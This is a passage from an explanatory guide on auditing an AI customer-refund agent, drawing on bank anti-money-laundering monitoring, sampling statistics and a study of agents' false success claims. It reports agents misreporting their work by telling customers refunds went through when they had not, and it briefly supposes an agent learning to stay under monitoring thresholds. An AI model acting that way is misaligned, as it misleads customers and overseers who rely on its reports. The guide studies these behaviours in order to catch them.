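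The auditor may replace a task if the question doesn't apply to it. The AICPA's example is a voided document, which the auditor may replace after confirming that it was properly voided. For the retailer, the equivalent would be spam or a test message from its own engineers. To prevent cherry-picking, the auditor should randomly draw spare tasks at the start and use them in the order they were drawn.

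The reason the evidence is missing also matters. If the agent loses its trace mainly when it crashes, the tasks without traces probably contain more errors than the rest, and the auditor should check any that weren't sampled, even if the sample passes.

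## Screening every task for likely errors

A random sample of 299 tasks will usually miss an error that happens only once or twice a month. To catch such errors, the retailer can have software screen all 10,000 tasks and flag suspicious ones for a person to read. The ledger match already covers every refund the agent reported, so screening is most useful for errors the match can't find, such as the agent wrongly turning a customer away.

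Banks screen payments for signs of money laundering in a similar way, and people auditing agents could easily repeat some of the banks' mistakes.

### How banks monitor transactions

US banks have to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. A big bank processes too many payments for people to read, so software makes the first selection. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in its case against TD Bank describes how the software compares transactions with *scenarios*, which are rules for patterns that may point to money laundering. A match produces an alert, and an analyst then decides whether the transaction is suspicious.

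Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, so criminals often split a large sum into smaller deposits. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives an example of a filter that picks out deposits of about $3,000 that total about $30,000 within 15 days. Those amounts and the number of days are the filter's *thresholds*.

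The manual lists five stages, and each has a rough equivalent at the retailer.

| Stage | At a bank | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A customer's cash deposits reach $30,000 in 15 days | The agent refuses a refund without opening the order |
| Investigation | An analyst looks at the customer's business and past deposits | The auditor reads the customer's message and the refund policy |
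| Decision | A person or committee decides whether to report it, and records why | The auditor marks the task right or wrong |
| Report | The bank files a report within 30 days of judging the activity suspicious | The retailer pays the customer |
| Follow-up | The bank reviews the account again after 90 days | The auditor checks whether the agent still makes the same mistake |

An alert is only a reason to review the activity, since an inheritance or a house sale can trigger one. The 30 days therefore don't start until somebody has done that review. Alerts also come from people, including bank employees who notice something odd. The retailer's equivalent would be a complaint, or a note from an employee who took over a conversation.

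### Setting the threshold

With a low threshold, analysts spend their time investigating honest customers, but with a high one, they miss launderers. They can't see these misses in the alerts because nobody investigates the customers below the threshold. Banks therefore also investigate a sample of those customers, a practice called *below-the-line testing*. In *above-the-line testing*, they check whether the alerts just above the threshold were worth investigating.

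Suppose a bank's software sends an alert when a customer deposits $30,000 or more in cash within 15 days.

| Deposits in 15 days | Customers | Investigated | Suspicious | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $24,999 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $25,000 to $29,999 | 300 | 100 | 6 | 18 |
| $30,000 to $34,999 (alerts) | 150 | 150 | 12 | 12 |
| $35,000 or more (alerts) | 250 | 250 | 60 | 60 |

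The present threshold produces 400 alerts, of which 72 turn out to be suspicious. Lowering it to $25,000 would add 300 alerts and about 18 suspicious customers, a yield of 6%. The 150 alerts just above the present threshold yield 8%, so a bank that considers those worth investigating should probably lower the threshold. If none of the 150 had been suspicious, the bank could have considered raising the threshold to $35,000.

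Some customers below $25,000 may also be dishonest. A sample of 100 contained no suspicious cases, which puts the upper limit at 3%, or 18 customers in that group.

Setting thresholds according to how many alerts the staff can handle can leave errors unreviewed. Abrigo, which sells monitoring software, points to a $185 million penalty that FinCEN imposed on U.S. Bank in 2018, partly for capping its alerts. Under a cap, the number of launderers a bank finds depends on how many analysts it employs. A retailer that reviews its 500 most suspicious tasks each month would have the same problem, because it would still review only 500 in a month when the refund tool broke down.

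When a bank discovers that a scenario was missing or badly set, fixing it helps only with future transactions. In a *look-back*, the bank runs the corrected scenario on past transactions, investigates the alerts and files the reports it should have filed at the time. Regulators sometimes order one after they find a serious gap.

The retailer can do look-backs too. If the auditor learns in June that the agent has refused all gift returns since its prompt changed in March, the retailer can search the logs since then to find the customers the agent turned away. It can still pay these customers if it kept the logs, whereas laundered money has usually been moved by the time of a look-back.

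### Rules for testing the screen

New York has unusually specific rules for banks' monitoring systems. According to Recor (2021), in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, the state proposed them after four years of investigations found weak governance, oversight and accountability at the banks it regulates. Part 504 of its banking regulations (available from Justia) requires banks to use scenarios with thresholds, document the assumptions behind each scenario, and test the whole system before and after they start using it, including whether the right data reaches it. Banks must also certify by April 15 each year that they comply, according to the regulator's answers to their questions, reproduced in Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017).

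Federal guidance on the statistical models that banks use is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. It recommends *outcomes analysis* (comparing a model's output with what happened) and continued monitoring as products and customers change, but banks face no criticism simply for departing from the guidance.

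The guidance doesn't treat simple fixed rules as models, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. At a bank, it would cover a traditional statistical classifier but not a plain dollar threshold or a language model that judges other models' work. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The examiners' manual still calls for banks to test even simple thresholds periodically, limit who can change them and have someone independent validate the system.

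FinCEN wants to judge banks more by whether their anti-money-laundering programmes work. In a fact sheet on its April proposal, FinCEN (2026) separates flaws in a programme's design from failures in operating it. The rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### The payments TD Bank didn't monitor

TD Bank's monitoring failed in both ways. In October 2024, the bank, then the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties and accept an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

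From about 2011, the bank left some types of payment out of its monitoring, including domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and transfers between its own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not check 92% of transactions. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value.

Judging by the two percentages, the transactions TD Bank monitored were about four times as large on average as the ones it didn't. But the bank had excluded payments by type rather than size, and the excluded ones carried a mix of higher and lower risks. After 2008 it didn't systematically review whether the exclusions still made sense. Employees repeatedly proposed monitoring the unmonitored payments, without success.

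Some payments reached the monitoring software but had almost no chance of causing an alert. In 2020, the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money from a phone, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. An alert required more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but a personal customer could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The following year, bank executives told the OCC that they had scenario-based monitoring of Zelle.

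In about 2011, the bank had also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that those scenarios might have caught. From 2018 to 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios, although an executive had assured an oversight committee that it tested all of them.

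Even a good alert helps only if someone reads it carefully. One launderer's network moved about $474 million through the bank, sometimes depositing over a million dollars in cash in a day. Internal reports in 2020 repeatedly flagged accounts in the network for unusual activity. Only one executive received the reports, and she didn't read them carefully because she assumed that other executives received them too.

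The Department of Justice traces many of these decisions to a policy of keeping budgets flat. The retailer will face similar pressure on a smaller scale, since every new rule creates work. It could easily make the Zelle mistake if it let the agent issue store credit of up to $200 and screened the credits with an old rule for card refunds above $500. The dashboard would show store credit as monitored, but no credit would ever trigger an alert.

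The auditor should count how many tasks of each kind each rule checked and how many it flagged. A kind of task that no rule covers is a gap in the screening. A rule that has flagged nothing for months may be working, but the auditor should test it on a planted error. Each rule also needs a named person who reads its alerts.

### Where agents are easier to check

Banks seldom learn whether an alert was right. FFIEC's manual doesn't require them to confirm that a crime took place, because that is law enforcement's job, and it calls the decision to report "an inherently subjective judgment". A bank may therefore report an honest customer or fail to report a criminal. Its false-alert rate usually measures how often its own analysts decided not to file a report.

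False alerts do harm, whatever their exact rate. A consultant told TD Bank in 2019 that its outdated thresholds produced so many alerts that staff struggled to focus on high-risk customers.

The retailer can often find out whether the agent handled a task correctly. An auditor can check a reported refund by looking for the payment, and a doubtful refusal by reading the policy or asking the customer. The retailer can therefore measure a screen's *precision*, the share of flagged tasks that the agent got wrong, and estimate its *recall*, the share of all the tasks the agent got wrong that the screen flags. To estimate recall, the auditor also has to check some tasks the screen didn't flag, as in below-the-line testing.

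Money launderers also study banks' thresholds and stay under them. A refund agent ordinarily has no reason to do this, but it might learn to if its developer trained it to avoid flags.

### A screen for false success

Advani's June 2026 study of false success measured how well a simple text classifier and an *LLM judge* screen agents' runs. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a run and decides whether the agent completed the task.

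The first dataset contained 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from τ²-bench, by agents using eight models. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of them as failures by checking the final state. Advani sorted these failures by searching each agent's last message for two lists of phrases. If the message contained a claim such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human", the run counted as a false success. If it contained only an admission, it counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

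The second set was 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday applications, by agents using four older models such as GPT-4o. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished, so Advani could compare that entry with the benchmark's test results without interpreting any text. Advani left out two other agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished.

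| Setting | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | Not comparable |

In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can look at her own phone and see whether it works. That may be why false success was so rare there, but only one setting allowed this kind of check, so other differences could explain it. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model on τ²-bench, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote long chains of reasoning, but used them to explain why an action should have worked rather than to check that it had.

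Advani trained the text classifier to tell false successes from real ones. It weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are, then combines many small decision trees to produce a score. The judge in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five judges Advani tried. It read each run without the agent's last message.

| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
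|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The classifier's recall at a 10% flag rate isn't directly comparable with the judge's, though it is more than five times as high, because false successes seem to have been much more common in the judge's data. Recall, precision and flag rate together determine how common false successes were, and the results imply about 7% of runs for the classifier and about 45% for the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, so even a perfect judge would have had much lower recall than the classifier's 72%.

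A fairer measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a screen gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect screen scores 1. The classifier still did clearly better, scoring 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, while the judge scored 0.64.

The 72% is probably too high as well. The recall and precision in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.9, so they seem to come from an easier test in which the training and test data shared tasks. If each screen's scores follow bell curves and 7% of runs are false successes, a screen with an AUROC of 0.83 would find about 46% of the false successes when flagging 10% of runs, and one with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 21%. By this rough estimate, the classifier's advantage is closer to two to one.

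Precision would also be lower for the retailer, because false successes are rarer there. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 tasks are false successes and the classifier flags 1,000 tasks. If it finds 72% of the false successes, 144 of the flagged tasks are wrong, a precision of 14%. If it finds 46%, precision is 9%. At ten minutes each, reading the 1,000 flagged tasks takes 167 hours, as much time as approving all 10,000 by hand at a minute each.

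### Why the judges were misled

Advani had the five judges assess 295 runs using several versions of the instructions. Some required the judge to go through a checklist or consider each turn in order. One included the benchmark's description of the task, including the actions the agent was expected to take. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 even with the task description.

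According to Advani, the judges took confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs that ended confidently 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. An agent can say "your refund has been processed" whether or not it has issued the refund.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Advani removed the last message, Sonnet's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, and the other judges' scores stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. Those judges must also have missed the evidence in the tool calls or been unable to interpret it.

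The AppWorld results are weaker evidence against judges. Every run in that test failed. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. A perfect judge would answer "no" every time, so it would give both groups the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The judges' best AUROC of 0.54 is therefore little evidence of how accurate they are. The classifier's AUROC was 0.95 on the same two groups, but an auditor could separate them perfectly by reading the word the agent had put in the database.

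The judges are also old. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and stronger models may well score above 0.65, but a retailer shouldn't assume that a newer judge has fixed the problem. Two of Advani's judges were reasoning models, and neither beat Sonnet.

The difference in speed matters less. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run and a judge takes about four seconds, but even the judge would need only 11 hours a month to check the retailer's 10,000 tasks on one connection.

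### Training the classifier for another job

A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. It had learned words that go with failure in one business, and the other business uses different words. It scored higher, 0.91 on average, when Advani tested it on a model left out of the training data. Training on agents from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave 0.73.

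Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new business improved a simple linear classifier's score from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83. But the classifier built from decision trees, which Advani had used in the comparison with the judge, fell close to chance when examples were added.

At an error rate of 2%, a retailer would need to read about 5,000 randomly sampled tasks to find 100 false successes. The ledger match provides them without this reading. In the bad month with 550 missing refunds, it would have produced 550 labelled examples.

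Advani also tested what happens when a failed agent sounds more confident. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through. The classifier changed its verdict on 10 of the 50, and two judges each changed theirs on 11 of 45. Advani concludes that both kinds of screen are about equally vulnerable.

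But the verdicts changed in opposite directions. After the rewriting, every run was a false success. The classifier correctly changed its verdict to "false success" on 10 runs but missed the other 40. The judges' verdicts, when they changed, went wrongly from "failed" to "completed", but the judges still identified 34 of the 45 failures. On this small test, the judges seem to have done considerably better than the classifier.

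One reason may be that these runs contained other signs of failure, such as a transfer to staff, which an ordinary false success would lack. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and combining their scores, with three-quarters of the weight on the classifier, raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86.

### Rules for the refund agent

Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose runs for human review, and checking the actual records when the stakes are high. The retailer has a detailed log of its agent's tool calls, so it can also write rules that don't depend on the agent's wording.

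| Rule | Threshold | What it may find | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a refund, but no refund call succeeded | None | False success | Staff had already paid, and the agent was confirming it |
| Agent refuses a refund without opening the order | None | Wrong refusal | Customer asked about the policy before buying anything |
| Customer writes again about the same order | Within 14 days | Problem not solved | Message only says thanks |
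| Payment differs from the amount the agent quoted | More than two cents | Wrong amount | Customer decided to keep one of the items |
| Several refunds to one customer add up to a large sum | More than $500 in 15 days | Payments split to avoid approval | Customer returned several items |
| Refusals rise sharply | Twice the usual daily share | Fault in a tool or prompt | Returns after a sale with special terms |

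In the retailer's bad month, the first rule would have flagged 470 of the 550 missing refunds (85%) on the day the agent reported them. It would have missed the other 80, which failed at settlement.

A similar pattern was a strong sign of false success on AppWorld, where agents repeatedly read records, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. Advani told the judges that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change by only reading data, but GPT-4o still scored 0.54, and Sonnet did worse with the hint than without it. The rule worked poorly as a hint for judges, but ordinary code can apply it exactly.

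The rule about repeated refunds adds up payments over time, like the banks' filter for split cash deposits, so it would catch two $300 refunds for the same television.

Rules about refusals cover tasks that the ledger match does little to check. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 40 of the 2,000 customers who get no refund. The retailer flags refusals when the agent never opened the order or the customer wrote again within two weeks. These rules flag 200 refusals, of which 24 are wrong. An auditor can read the flagged refusals in 33 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000. Precision is only 12%, but the auditor finds a wronged customer about every 80 minutes, rather than about every eight hours when reading refusals at random.

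Deciding whether a cracked lid justifies a refund takes some judgement, so a judge could reduce the reading further. The retailer should give it the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, but leave out the agent's closing message, which is most likely to mislead it. The judge could then rank the 200 flagged refusals from most to least doubtful. If it is no better than Advani's judges, the auditor loses very little, as long as somebody still reads the whole list.

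## Combining screening with random samples

An auditor who reads only flagged tasks can find many errors without learning how many there are. Suppose the retailer's auditor wants to know how often the agent failed to solve a customer's problem. A screen flags 1,000 of the month's 10,000 tasks, and the auditor reviews all 1,000 and finds 500 failures. The screen's precision is therefore 50%, but the agent's failure rate across all tasks is still unknown. It could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 9,000 unflagged tasks failed, to 95%, if all of them did.

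Comparing one month with the next doesn't help either. If the auditor finds 300 failures among the flagged tasks next month, the agent may have improved, or it may have started failing in ways that the screen doesn't catch.

The auditor can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks. If 6 of 300 sampled tasks (2%) are failures, the auditor would estimate about 180 failures among the 9,000 unflagged tasks and about 680 in total, an error rate of 6.8%.

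Only the estimate of 180 failures among unflagged tasks is uncertain, because the auditor has counted the other 500. For six errors, the Poisson table gives a factor of 11.84, so the upper limit on the failure rate for unflagged tasks is 11.84 ÷ 300, or 3.9%. That is about 355 failures, which brings the upper limit for the month to about 855 failures, or roughly 8.5%.

The same sample also lets us estimate the screen's recall. The screen caught 500 of an estimated 680 failures, or 74%, though its recall could be as low as 58% if there were 855 failures.

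### Three ways to use 1,300 reviews

These 1,300 reviews take 217 hours at ten minutes each. The auditor could have divided the reviews differently, and the table compares the options by the number of failures found and by the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate.

| Design | Flagged tasks reviewed | Unflagged tasks reviewed | Standard error | Failures found |
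|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of all tasks | About 130 | About 1,170 | 0.7 points | About 88 |
| Every flagged task, plus a random sample of the rest | 1,000 | 300 | 0.7 points | 506 |
| Best split for estimating the rate | 370 | 930 | 0.5 points | About 200 |

The best split for estimation, called *Neyman allocation*, gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. This product is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 for flagged tasks and 9,000 × 0.14 = 1,260 for unflagged tasks, so flagged tasks get 28% of the reviews.

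The flagged group has most of the failures, but 370 reviews are enough to estimate its error rate to within about 2.6 points. Because the group holds only a tenth of the tasks, this adds just 0.26 points of uncertainty to the overall rate. Reviewing the other 630 flagged tasks would help about 315 more customers but barely improve the estimate.

The best design therefore depends on whether the goal is to repair failures or to measure them. Most months the retailer should probably review every flagged task, since this gives about as good an estimate as a simple random sample and finds nearly six times as many failures. If the managers are deciding whether to keep the agent, the more precise estimate may matter more than finding more failures.

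The US tax authority, the IRS, has the same two aims and runs separate audits for each. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It audits other returns because the people who filed them seem likely to owe money, and leaves those returns out of the estimate.

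Working with the IRS, the researchers used its random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one design could both collect underpaid tax and estimate underpayment across the whole population. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of tax but gave substantially biased population estimates. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias. The researchers' own method selected returns with known probabilities, which were higher for riskier returns. It collected comparable revenue and gave unbiased estimates, although the estimates varied more.

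Random audits are hard to defend when budgets are tight. Critics of the IRS programme say it burdens honest taxpayers, and the programme has been shrinking. The retailer's managers will notice that reviewing the random sample took 50 hours and found six failures, while reviewing the flagged tasks took 167 hours and found 500. If they cancel the sample, they won't know whether the screen misses 180 failures or 1,800.

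### Weighting each review

The estimate of 680 is an example of *inverse-probability weighting*. Each failure the auditor finds counts as 1 divided by the probability that the auditor would review that task:

estimated failures = sum of 1 ÷ π over the failures found,

where π is the probability of review. Every flagged task had a probability of 1, so each of the 500 failures counts once. An unflagged task had a probability of 300 ÷ 9,000, or 1 in 30, so each of the six failures counts as 30. The total is 500 + 180 = 680.

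The formula works for any number of groups, as long as the auditor knows each task's probability of being reviewed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that these probabilities are easier to know in an audit than in most studies with missing data. An auditor decides which tasks to review and can write down the probabilities beforehand, whereas a pollster has to guess why some people didn't answer.

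Informally chosen tasks can bias the estimate if they are counted as part of the random sample. Suppose a supervisor refers an unflagged task to the auditor because the customer sounded angry. The retailer should fix the problem, but the auditor can't count it as 30 failures, because the task wasn't drawn at random. If supervisors do this often, the auditor can add "referred by a supervisor" to the screen's rules for the next month and review all such tasks.

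Weighting can't account for tasks that had no chance of review. If the retailer exempts refunds under $20 from the audit, the estimate doesn't cover them. Very small probabilities also cause problems. If the auditor gives the safest-looking tasks a 1 in 500 chance of review, a single failure found among them adds 500 to the estimate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) therefore sets a minimum probability for every task.

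### Using the screen's predictions

A screen can also improve the estimate from a simple random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's predictions for many items with correct answers for a few. For an error rate, the calculation is

estimated rate = average prediction for all tasks + average of (result − prediction) in the random sample,

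where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The second average corrects the predictions for their errors.

Suppose earlier months suggest that 50% of flagged tasks and 2% of unflagged tasks are failures. With 1,000 flagged tasks, the average prediction for the month is 6.8%. The auditor draws 1,300 tasks at random and gets 150 flagged ones instead of the expected 130. The sample contains 101 failures, or 7.8%.

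Part of that is because the random sample happened to include tasks that were more likely to fail. For these 1,300 tasks, the predictions add up to 98 failures, or 7.5%. The agent did 0.2 points worse than predicted, and adding that to the 6.8% predicted for all tasks gives an estimate of 7.0%.

With this screen, the method cuts the standard error of a 1,300-task random sample from 0.70 to 0.57 points. Neyman allocation would cut it to 0.49, so more than half of the possible improvement comes from the calculation alone, without changing which tasks the auditor reads.

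Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a formula that covers both weighting and predictions. With N tasks, and a prediction f and a result Y for each,

estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × [sum of f over all tasks + sum of (Y − f) ÷ π over the reviewed tasks].

Setting every prediction to zero leaves inverse-probability weighting. Giving every task the same probability of review leaves prediction-powered inference.

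A poor screen doesn't bias the result. The auditor reviews a task with probability π and divides its correction, Y − f, by π, so on average the task contributes f + π × (Y − f) ÷ π. This equals Y, however bad the prediction f was.

A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the screen is useless and flags 1,000 tasks at random. On average, the auditor finds 68 failures among them and 20.4 in the sample of 300 unflagged tasks, so the estimated total is still 68 + 20.4 × 30 = 680. But the standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points, nearly twice that of a simple random sample with the same number of reviews.

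Overconfident predictions can also be worse than none. If the auditor treats every flag as a certain failure and every unflagged task as a certain success, the standard error for 1,300 random reviews is 0.72 points, slightly above the 0.70 without a screen. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ estimated from the data. With a λ of 0, the auditor ignores the screen, and with a λ of 1, the predictions count in full. Here the best value is 0.48, the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged tasks, and it brings the standard error back down to 0.57.

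This assumes that the screen's predictions don't depend on the reviews they are combined with. If the retailer trains its screen on this month's reviews, it should split them into parts and predict the verdicts in each part with a screen trained on the others. The reviewers' verdicts also have to be right, because the formula treats them as the truth.

A screen saves more reading when its predictions explain a larger share of the variation in human verdicts, a share called *R²*. In one of Kim's examples, a language model rates 2,000 items with an *R²* of 0.7, and 65 human reviews then give the precision of 200. With an *R²* of 0, the model saves no human reviews, no matter how many items it rates. The retailer's screen has an *R²* of about 0.33, so by Kim's formula, about 910 random reviews combined with the screen would give the same precision as 1,300 without it.

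Zrnic and Candès go further and review tasks more often when the model's predictions are uncertain. In their experiments, this could save more than 80% of the reviews that standard methods needed. However, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that a model's uncertainty scores may be poor, which can make the estimates very noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, propose learning a smoother reviewing rule from the data. Varying the review probability may bring little gain anyway. In one of Ameur's simulations, reviewing every task with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal rule. For the retailer, two groups of tasks, each with a fixed review probability, are probably enough.

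### Looking at the results too often

Ordinary confidence limits apply only when the sample size is chosen beforehand. If auditors check the results after each review and stop as soon as they look good, every check gives a bad agent another chance to pass. Enlarging a sample after it fails has the same effect.

Testing repeatedly as data accumulate can raise the error rate well above the intended level. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated testing a fair coin at five points over 200 flips. The coin was wrongly judged biased in 16.5% of runs, instead of the intended 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effect and tested it after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations produced a false positive at some point. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after each of 3,000 tasks, it excluded the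 true success rate at least once in 46.5% of runs.

Other methods stay valid however often the auditor looks, but they need more data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial with a real but modest effect. With 200 pupils in each group, a test planned for that size detected the effect 52% of the time, while tests that allowed constant checking had detected it by then 17–21% of the time. An auditor can compromise by planning a few looks in advance and setting stricter limits for each.

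For a monthly report, the retailer may as well fix the sample size and wait for the full results. Constant checking makes more sense when stopping early is valuable, for example when a new agent is on trial and people are approving its work until it passes.

### Betting against the agent

Election officials have this problem when they check a vote count. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. As *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes, the audit is guaranteed to confirm the result if the announced winner really won. If not, the chance that it wrongly confirms the result is no more than a limit set beforehand, such as 5%.

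The retailer's auditor can use the same method to test whether an agent is good enough. Suppose the managers will accept an agent that fails on fewer than 5% of tasks. The auditor starts from the opposite claim, that the error rate is at least 5%, and places imaginary bets against it with a starting stake of $1.

The auditor draws tasks at random from everything the agent did, not just the flagged tasks. Each correct task multiplies the stake by 1.0263, and each error halves it. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 1.0263 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1. If the error rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. A large stake is therefore evidence against the claim that the error rate is at least 5%, and the auditor rejects that claim when the stake reaches $20.

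The $20 comes from *Ville's inequality*, under which a stake in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to 20 times its starting value. If an auditor who always stopped at $20 got there more than one time in 20, the average result would be above $1, and the game wouldn't be fair. The limit covers the whole game, so the auditor can check the stake after every task.

| Errors found | Correct tasks needed to reach $20 |
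|---|---|
| 0 | 116 |
| 1 | 143 |
| 2 | 169 |
| 3 | 196 |

A fixed sample needs only 59 tasks, all correct, to rule out a 5% error rate. It is an extreme version of the same bet, in which each correct task multiplies the stake by 1 ÷ 0.95 and a single error loses everything. The gentler bet needs about twice as many tasks if the agent makes no errors, but it can recover from an error with about 27 more correct tasks.

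Halving the stake for each error works best if the agent's true error rate is about 2.5%. At that rate the auditor needs about 375 reviews on average, and at 1% about 160. At 4%, the stake tends to shrink even though the agent is good enough, so the auditor should make smaller bets. The auditor may change the size of each bet, but only before seeing its result.

With the 6.8% error rate in the earlier example, the agent would usually never pass. An election official would then count every ballot. The retailer would more likely stop checking at some point and treat the agent as unproven, which doesn't increase the risk of passing a bad agent.

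### Confidence sequences and financial audits

The auditor can place bets like these against every possible error rate at once, each with its own $1. The rates whose stakes have stayed below $20 form a range that the auditor can update after every task. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows how to do this efficiently. The successive ranges form a *confidence sequence*, which means there is at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval gives that assurance only for a single sample size.

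The ranges are wider in return. After 300 tasks with no errors, the halving bet rules out error rates above about 2.0%, whereas a fixed sample of 300 rules out rates above 1.0%.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to company accounts. Its audit estimates what fraction of the recorded money is wrong and weights each transaction by its amount, whereas an election audit tests an announced result and counts every ballot equally. The financial audit stops when the range for that fraction is narrow enough. For the retailer's $2 million in refunds, a range 5 percentage points wide would span $100,000.

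The auditor draws larger transactions more often, as in monetary-unit sampling, and corrects for this by dividing each error found by that transaction's probability of selection. The amounts already checked narrow the range further. If the auditor has checked $1.5 million of $2 million in refunds and found $10,000 of overpayments, total overpayments must be between $10,000 and $510,000, because the unchecked refunds can add at most $500,000.

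The auditor can also use an AI system's scores for how wrong each transaction is likely to be. If the scores are known to be accurate, the auditor can use them to choose which transactions to check. If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor can use them as a correction whose size depends on how well they have matched the results so far, and which shrinks towards zero if they turn out to be useless.

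In the researchers' simulations, drawing transactions by size greatly reduced the number of checks, and good scores reduced it further. But the evidence comes only from simulations, some with only 200 transactions, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work. The method also assumes that no transaction is off by more than its recorded amount. That assumption holds for overpaid refunds, but the auditor would again have to start from the amounts owed to catch underpaid ones.

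### When a new version restarts the count

Suppose the auditor has reviewed 96 tasks without finding an error, and the stake has grown to $12.10. The developer then replaces the model with a version that fails on 8% of tasks. If the auditor keeps the $12.10, the stake will reach $20 after only 20 more correct tasks, and the new version has a 19% chance of getting 20 right in a row. The auditor could easily approve a bad agent because of the old version's results.

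Ameur and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single, unchanging agent working on independently drawn tasks, and say that it doesn't hold across updates. The stake should therefore go back to $1 after each update.

| Change | Restart the count? |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or refund tool | Yes |
| New refund policy or definition of success | Yes |
| New screen or new probabilities of review | No, if the auditor sets them before drawing the next task |
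| Larger or smaller bets | No, under the same condition |

The monthly estimate doesn't have this problem. If the auditor draws at random from the finished list of 10,000 tasks, 6.8% is a fair estimate for the month even if the model changed on the 15th, though it doesn't describe either version of the model.

An agent's error rate can also change while the agent stays the same, for example when the Christmas rush brings more difficult returns. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes an alarm for such cases that limits the chance of a false alert. The retailer could run such an alarm alongside the count.

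It might seem possible to avoid new reviews by reusing what the auditor already knows about the screen. In the example, the screen flagged 74% of failures and 5.4% of successes. A standard correction turns the share of flagged tasks into an error rate:

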